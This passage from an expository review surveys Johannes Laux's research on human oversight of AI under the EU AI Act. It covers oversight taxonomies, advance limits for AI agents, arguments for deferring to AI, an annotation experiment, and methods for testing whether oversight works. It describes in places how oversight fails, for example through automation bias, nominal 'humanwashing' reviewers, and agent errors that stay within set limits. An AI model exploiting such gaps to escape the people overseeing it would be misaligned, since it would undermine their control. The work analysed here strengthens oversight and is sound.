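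The taxonomy is less convincing for people who review an AI's output carefully before approving it. A radiologist who must sign every report, and refuses to sign bad ones, seems to be overseeing the AI that drafts them. Baum and Laux say that the classification depends on how one defines the process, so she might be a gate for the signed report and a switch for the draft. But the AI Act's article on human oversight requires two people to confirm a biometric match, and they are gates too. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to define the Act's terms, but anyone who applies their taxonomy to the Act will still have to explain that provision.

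Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias when the same person helps to run an AI-assisted process and oversees it. They offer two partial remedies. The organisation can add an independent overseer at another level, such as a hospital safety officer who looks for patterns across many patients while a radiologist corrects individual reports. The system can also show the radiologist where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

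Long experience with a system can also weaken an overseer's independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually learns to rely on the same signs of danger that its models use. She can override its alerts, but she may overlook dangers that the system fails to detect.

#### Setting limits for AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out many actions towards a goal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person cannot approve every action an agent takes on a long task. Watching an agent is also difficult. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices it.

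Baum and Laux think anticipatory oversight may still work here. For example, a company could let an agent pay refunds of up to £100 but not change a customer's bank details, and a manager could review these limits every week. Baum and Laux leave the full account to later work, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops the idea further.

Limits only protect against dangers that somebody thought of, and a thousand wrong refunds of £90 would stay within this limit. Limits alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, since the overseer must also be able to stop the system. For the few actions that nobody can undo, such as some payments, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests a gate that holds the risky action for a person to decide while the agent continues with anything that doesn't depend on it.

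### Should people defer to AI instead?

Laux wants to improve human oversight. In a February 2026 talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich of Syracuse University argued against prescribing it so widely. He argued that people who get advice from an AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when they need it most. Himmelreich compares them to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens. In his view, decision-makers who know their weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, or others may make that commitment for them.

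This objection is serious because an overseer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI decides 100 cases and gets 90 right. If an overseer corrects five of the ten errors but wrongly overrides nine of the 90 correct decisions, only 86 decisions end up correct. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens. In a review of more than a hundred studies, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, combining them lowered performance.

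In the 2023 article, Laux said that his principles were not meant to provide "arguments for eradicating human control", because keeping control of technology is the essence of oversight. This is a value judgment, and someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to share it. But he doesn't insist on a human veto everywhere. He mentions aircraft whose automation can override the pilot, and thinks the AI Act might allow similar overrides for some steps in a larger process.

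None of Laux's papers discussed here mentions Himmelreich, so any fuller reply has to be inferred. One inference is that a commitment to defer removes the gate but not all oversight. Somebody still has to choose the cases in which to defer, check the results and revise the commitment, which is anticipatory correction in Baum and Laux's sense. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) supports keeping such a role, arguing that people should defer to AI in some cases but remain ready to step in when there is evidence that it is wrong or outside its domain. Overseers may also misjudge when to step in, though error rates over thousands of cases should guide them better than their impression of a single case.

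A second inferred reply is that accuracy isn't always the right measure. If each error the overseer corrects would have done twice as much harm as a wrong override, then in the example above she prevents ten units of harm and causes nine. In the hiring example, there is no agreed correct answer. Given these replies, Himmelreich's argument is strongest when answers can be checked, errors are about equally harmful and the AI is clearly better. In those cases, Laux's own principle of justification seems to count against having a person approve each decision, because it requires evidence that the person helps.

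Wilson and colleagues object more to how people talk about oversight than to oversight itself. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for calling a system "human in the loop" to make it sound safe without saying what the human does. They also dislike the loop metaphor, because most systems that make decisions about people have nothing like the loop in a robot, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back.

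Laux had already addressed much of this in 2023. His principle of transparency requires deployers to disclose whether human involvement is real or only apparent, and he wanted standards to require information on overseers' performance. Baum and Laux also find the loop metaphor vague, but they keep the two phrases and define them exactly. That probably wouldn't satisfy Wilson and colleagues, since a company could still advertise a "human in the loop" who only clicks. Wilson and colleagues add that companies can use a nominal human to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the SCHUFA ruling would make that harder, although they were not writing about humanwashing.

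Laux has not settled what should happen when nobody can oversee a system effectively. Gaube and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Laux's principle of justification suggests that a public body should not use such a system for high-risk decisions, but he doesn't say so outright.

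## What has he tested by experiment, and where is his work applied?

Laux's principle of justification requires evidence, preferably from experiments, that human overseers can do their job. He has co-written one experimental study, but it concerns data annotators, who label the images or texts used to train AI systems. Their work affects overseers because a system trained on wrong labels makes more errors for overseers to catch.

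In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested whether clearer instructions or more money lead to better labels. Fabian Stephany is the economist from the advertising index, and Alice Liefgreen worked at University College London. Their working paper dates from 2023, and they revised it in August 2024.

### Does it help to spell out the rules?

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. A ban on "excessive speed" is an open-ended norm, because somebody has to decide what is excessive. (Law and economics calls this a "standard", a term unrelated to harmonised standards.) Rules take more work to write but less to interpret, so in theory they are the better choice when there are many similar cases. Facebook uses both. Moderators have to work out what "glorifying violence" means in its public Community Standards, but they have unpublished instructions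 for handling graphic images.

Annotators also handle many similar cases. Laux and his co-authors recruited 307 people through the online platform Prolific and asked each of them to judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half of the entrances were. Each participant received one of three sets of instructions at random.

| Instructions | What makes an entrance barrier-free | Accuracy |
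| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | It has no steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is fine. Ramps are easy and safe to use and have a handrail. | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | It has no steps, though a small doorstep or kerb is fine if technically necessary. Ramps are easy and safe to use. | 76.8% |
| Open-ended norm | Wheelchair users can get in without another person's help. | 74.9% |

Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if they had labelled eight of ten randomly chosen photographs correctly.

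Laux and colleagues report that rules improved accuracy by 14%. This is a relative gain, since 85.6 is 14% more than 74.9. The difference is 10.7 percentage points, or about 14 mistakes per 100 photographs instead of 25. The paper is careless about this in places and calls a relative gain of 13% in its regression "13 percentage points". (The regression's constant is 4.27, which only makes sense if it uses the logarithm of accuracy.)

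The bonus had a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, and the effect was statistically significant only among people who had the full rules. People with both the full rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7% in the paper's results, though the abstract gives 87.5%.

Annotators also took longer with rules, averaging 2.95 seconds per photograph compared with 2.56 seconds with the open-ended norm. Over 10,000 photographs, that would add about 65 minutes and yield about 1,070 more correct labels. The bonus raised the time from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds, which would add nearly two hours over 10,000 photographs and yield only about 190 more correct labels. The bonus itself would be an additional expense. These figures leave out the cost of writing the rules, which the study didn't measure but which a developer pays only once.

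Annotators' most worrying mistakes involved entrances that wheelchair users can't use. They recognised only 60% of these under the open-ended norm, compared with 76% under the rules. They did much better on accessible entrances, whatever their instructions. An AI system trained on such labels could learn to overlook barriers, which its users would discover only on arrival.

#### What the experiment can't settle

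The researchers judged answers by the same definition they gave to the rules group. Someone who knows only that a wheelchair user must manage without help could reasonably call a gentle ramp with no handrail barrier-free, but the researchers would count that as a mistake. The incomplete rules left out the handrail and the 2 cm limit, and people who received them did barely better than those with the open-ended norm. Most of the gain from the full rules therefore seems to come from those details.

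Laux and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, that the definition comes from German building codes, and that differing views of accessibility are undesirable. I think this is a good defence of using rules for this task. But it also makes the result less surprising, because the experiment mainly shows that people apply a definition better when they know it. It would have been a better test of rules in general if, for instance, wheelchair users had judged the entrances independently.

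The result is compatible with Laux's advice that standards bodies should not fix ethical thresholds. Building codes cover doorsteps, but there is no comparable agreement on how many qualified women a recruitment tool may wrongly reject. According to the paper, rules are a poor choice where varied interpretations are valuable, and experts may do better with more discretion.

It is also unclear how large the bonus seemed to participants. The paper describes £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, which makes the bonus two-thirds of base pay, but the instructions mention £4.50 per hour. At that rate, the average 4.68 minutes of labelling would earn 35p, and the bonus would be more than eight times that amount. This uncertainty is another reason to test a smaller bonus, which Laux and his co-authors suggest might be more efficient.

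The participants lived in Europe or North America, 83% had some university education, and only 26% had annotated data before. But much of the world's annotation is done by poorly paid workers in the Global South, who may do it all day. The claim that rules improve workers' wellbeing is also weak. With rules, more people said that the instructions "helped a lot" (56%, against 43% with the open-ended norm) and people had trouble with fewer photographs, but neither result measures wellbeing.

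Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) turned the study into a short commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, in the journal Big Data & Society. It argues that developers have an economic incentive to improve annotators' conditions. I found no later experiment by Laux.

These numbers aren't evidence about human oversight of a running system, because an annotator spends three seconds on a photograph and has no AI recommendation to resist. Laux and his co-authors draw a more modest link to oversight, which is that developers should document their annotation instructions so that overseers and auditors know how annotators labelled the training data. They also see the study as proof that testing human work on AI can be cheap. The participants' pay can't have exceeded about £1,850, excluding platform fees.

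### Advice to an office that didn't exist yet

Much of the AI Act consists of open-ended norms, such as "acceptable" risk and "effective" oversight. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office* (Pouget and Laux, 2023) was addressed to the people who would help put the Act into practice. The Carnegie Endowment, where Hadrien Pouget worked, published the letter.

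They compared the Act with the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which requires manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". By 2023, 901 harmonised standards explained what this meant for particular machines, including half a dozen on steel wire ropes. AI is harder to cover in this way because different uses raise different problems. An employer might use it to summarise a job interview, for example, or to conduct one.

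Pouget and Laux expected the first standards to be imprecise, so they wanted the Office to identify the most important uses of AI and press the standards bodies to be more specific about them. They also wanted it to warn judges and regulators that following a vague standard doesn't make a system trustworthy. Some questions might be better left to courts or outside auditors. The EU's regulation on medical devices, for example, relies heavily on auditors and had only 17 harmonised standards.

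The letter also asks the Office to follow court cases, including those under other laws. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. The government had kept SyRI's workings secret so that people couldn't game it, which made it hard for the court to tell whether the risk of discrimination was under control.

Pouget and Laux's most useful suggestion is that the Office should say publicly when the same "unpredictable" harm keeps happening. Developers sued over that harm would then find it harder to argue that nobody following current best practice could have predicted it. An office that follows many cases is more likely to notice such a pattern than a judge who sees one, but it would often depend on information that only the developers have.

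Pouget and Laux worried that the standards would not be ready by late 2025, when they expected the Act to apply in full. They were right about the standards but less accurate about the Office, which they thought would have little power to make decisions. The Commission set up the Office in 2024, and its tasks include enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced the Office's work.

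### A checklist or a trial?

Somebody will also have to check whether oversight under Article 14 is effective, and Laux has worked on this at GovTech Campus Deutschland, a Berlin organisation that connects public administration with the technology sector. According to *Executive Board Member Kevin Baum co-publishes research paper on Human Oversight*, from CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI, Laux guides a group of around 50 AI and data experts who meet at the Campus. They come from federal organisations, academia and civil society, and develop frameworks for human control of automated decisions.

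The group's first result was a workshop paper that Laux did not co-write, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). It compares two ways of testing. In one, an auditor uses a checklist, which could ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an overseer could have all three and still not press the button in time. It is also unclear how detailed the list should be, since items about the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts could be added almost without end.

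The alternative is to watch people oversee the system for a while and count how many errors they catch and correct. Researchers could also compare different designs, such as two ways of explaining the AI's output. These tests give real evidence of whether the oversight works, but they need people who know how to run them. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and the provider or deployer may have to repeat the test when the system or the staff change.

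Testing an overseer is more expensive when the AI system rarely makes errors. Suppose the system is wrong in one case out of 100 and the overseer needs two minutes per case. She would have to work for more than 33 hours to face ten errors on average. Testers could plant extra errors to save time, but that might make her more alert than she is in her normal job. The annotation study avoided this problem because every photograph was a test, and online workers could do the task without special training.

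Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible, though a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. I would rather choose the method based on risk, and require empirical tests where a missed error could do serious harm.

They also explain why leaving the matter open would be bad. Small companies may avoid using AI because they can't tell what the law requires, while others could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

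### Who watches what?

Laux also took part in a week-long seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in summer 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists him in the working groups on defining oversight and on its legal challenges. The participants also invented episodes of the television series Black Mirror, including one about Otto, a border agent whose job AI has reduced to a formality. He still feels powerless after the introduction of new oversight measures meant to make humans responsible.

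The framework by Gaube and colleagues, published in 2026, came out of this seminar. Under the framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer isn't enough.

The framework separates a task from its oversight and divides the oversight into three layers. An AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans is one example. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a wrong result for one patient. At the systemic layer, a developer reviews results from many patients and retrains the tool if its performance drops. At the compliance layer, a hospital officer checks whether the tool meets legal and contractual duties, and can demand changes. The radiologist can pass problems she can't solve to the other two.

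People at every layer follow the same steps: they monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and, if necessary, intervene. Separating these steps helps to locate a failure. A radiologist may miss an error because the software never showed her the relevant information, because she overlooked it or because she misunderstood it. More training could help if she misunderstood the information, but not if she never saw it because the software didn't show it.

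Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for describing an oversight scheme, and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it exposed gaps in responsibility. This tested whether experts can use the template, not whether the schemes they described would prevent harm.

They also point out that the more people rely on AI, the less they practise the skills they need to oversee it, a dilemma that no template can remove. A hospital that wants competent overseers in ten years may have to let radiologists read some scans without AI, even if this is slower.

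### Teaching and public talks

Laux and Ralph Schroeder teach *Artificial Intelligence for Policymaking*, an optional course for master's students at the Oxford Internet Institute. It mostly covers how governments can use AI to make policy, rather than how to regulate AI. According to the course description, students examine how reliable AI-produced knowledge is, much as Laux's thesis examined the knowledge of judges. The weekly topics include forecasting, the rule of law and the human factors of AI in the public sector, and students don't need to know how to program.

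He also discusses oversight with people in industry. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *What is the role of humans in the age of AI?* (2026), recorded on 27 February, he talked about the commercial and regulatory side of managing AI at work with Ali Shah and Maxine Setiawan, who work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture. Setiawan is a former OII student.

Laux's clearest public statements on AI agents are in co-written papers. The 2026 framework, like his work with Baum, points to limits set in advance, because real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact. No public statement by Laux on catastrophic risk from AI turned up.
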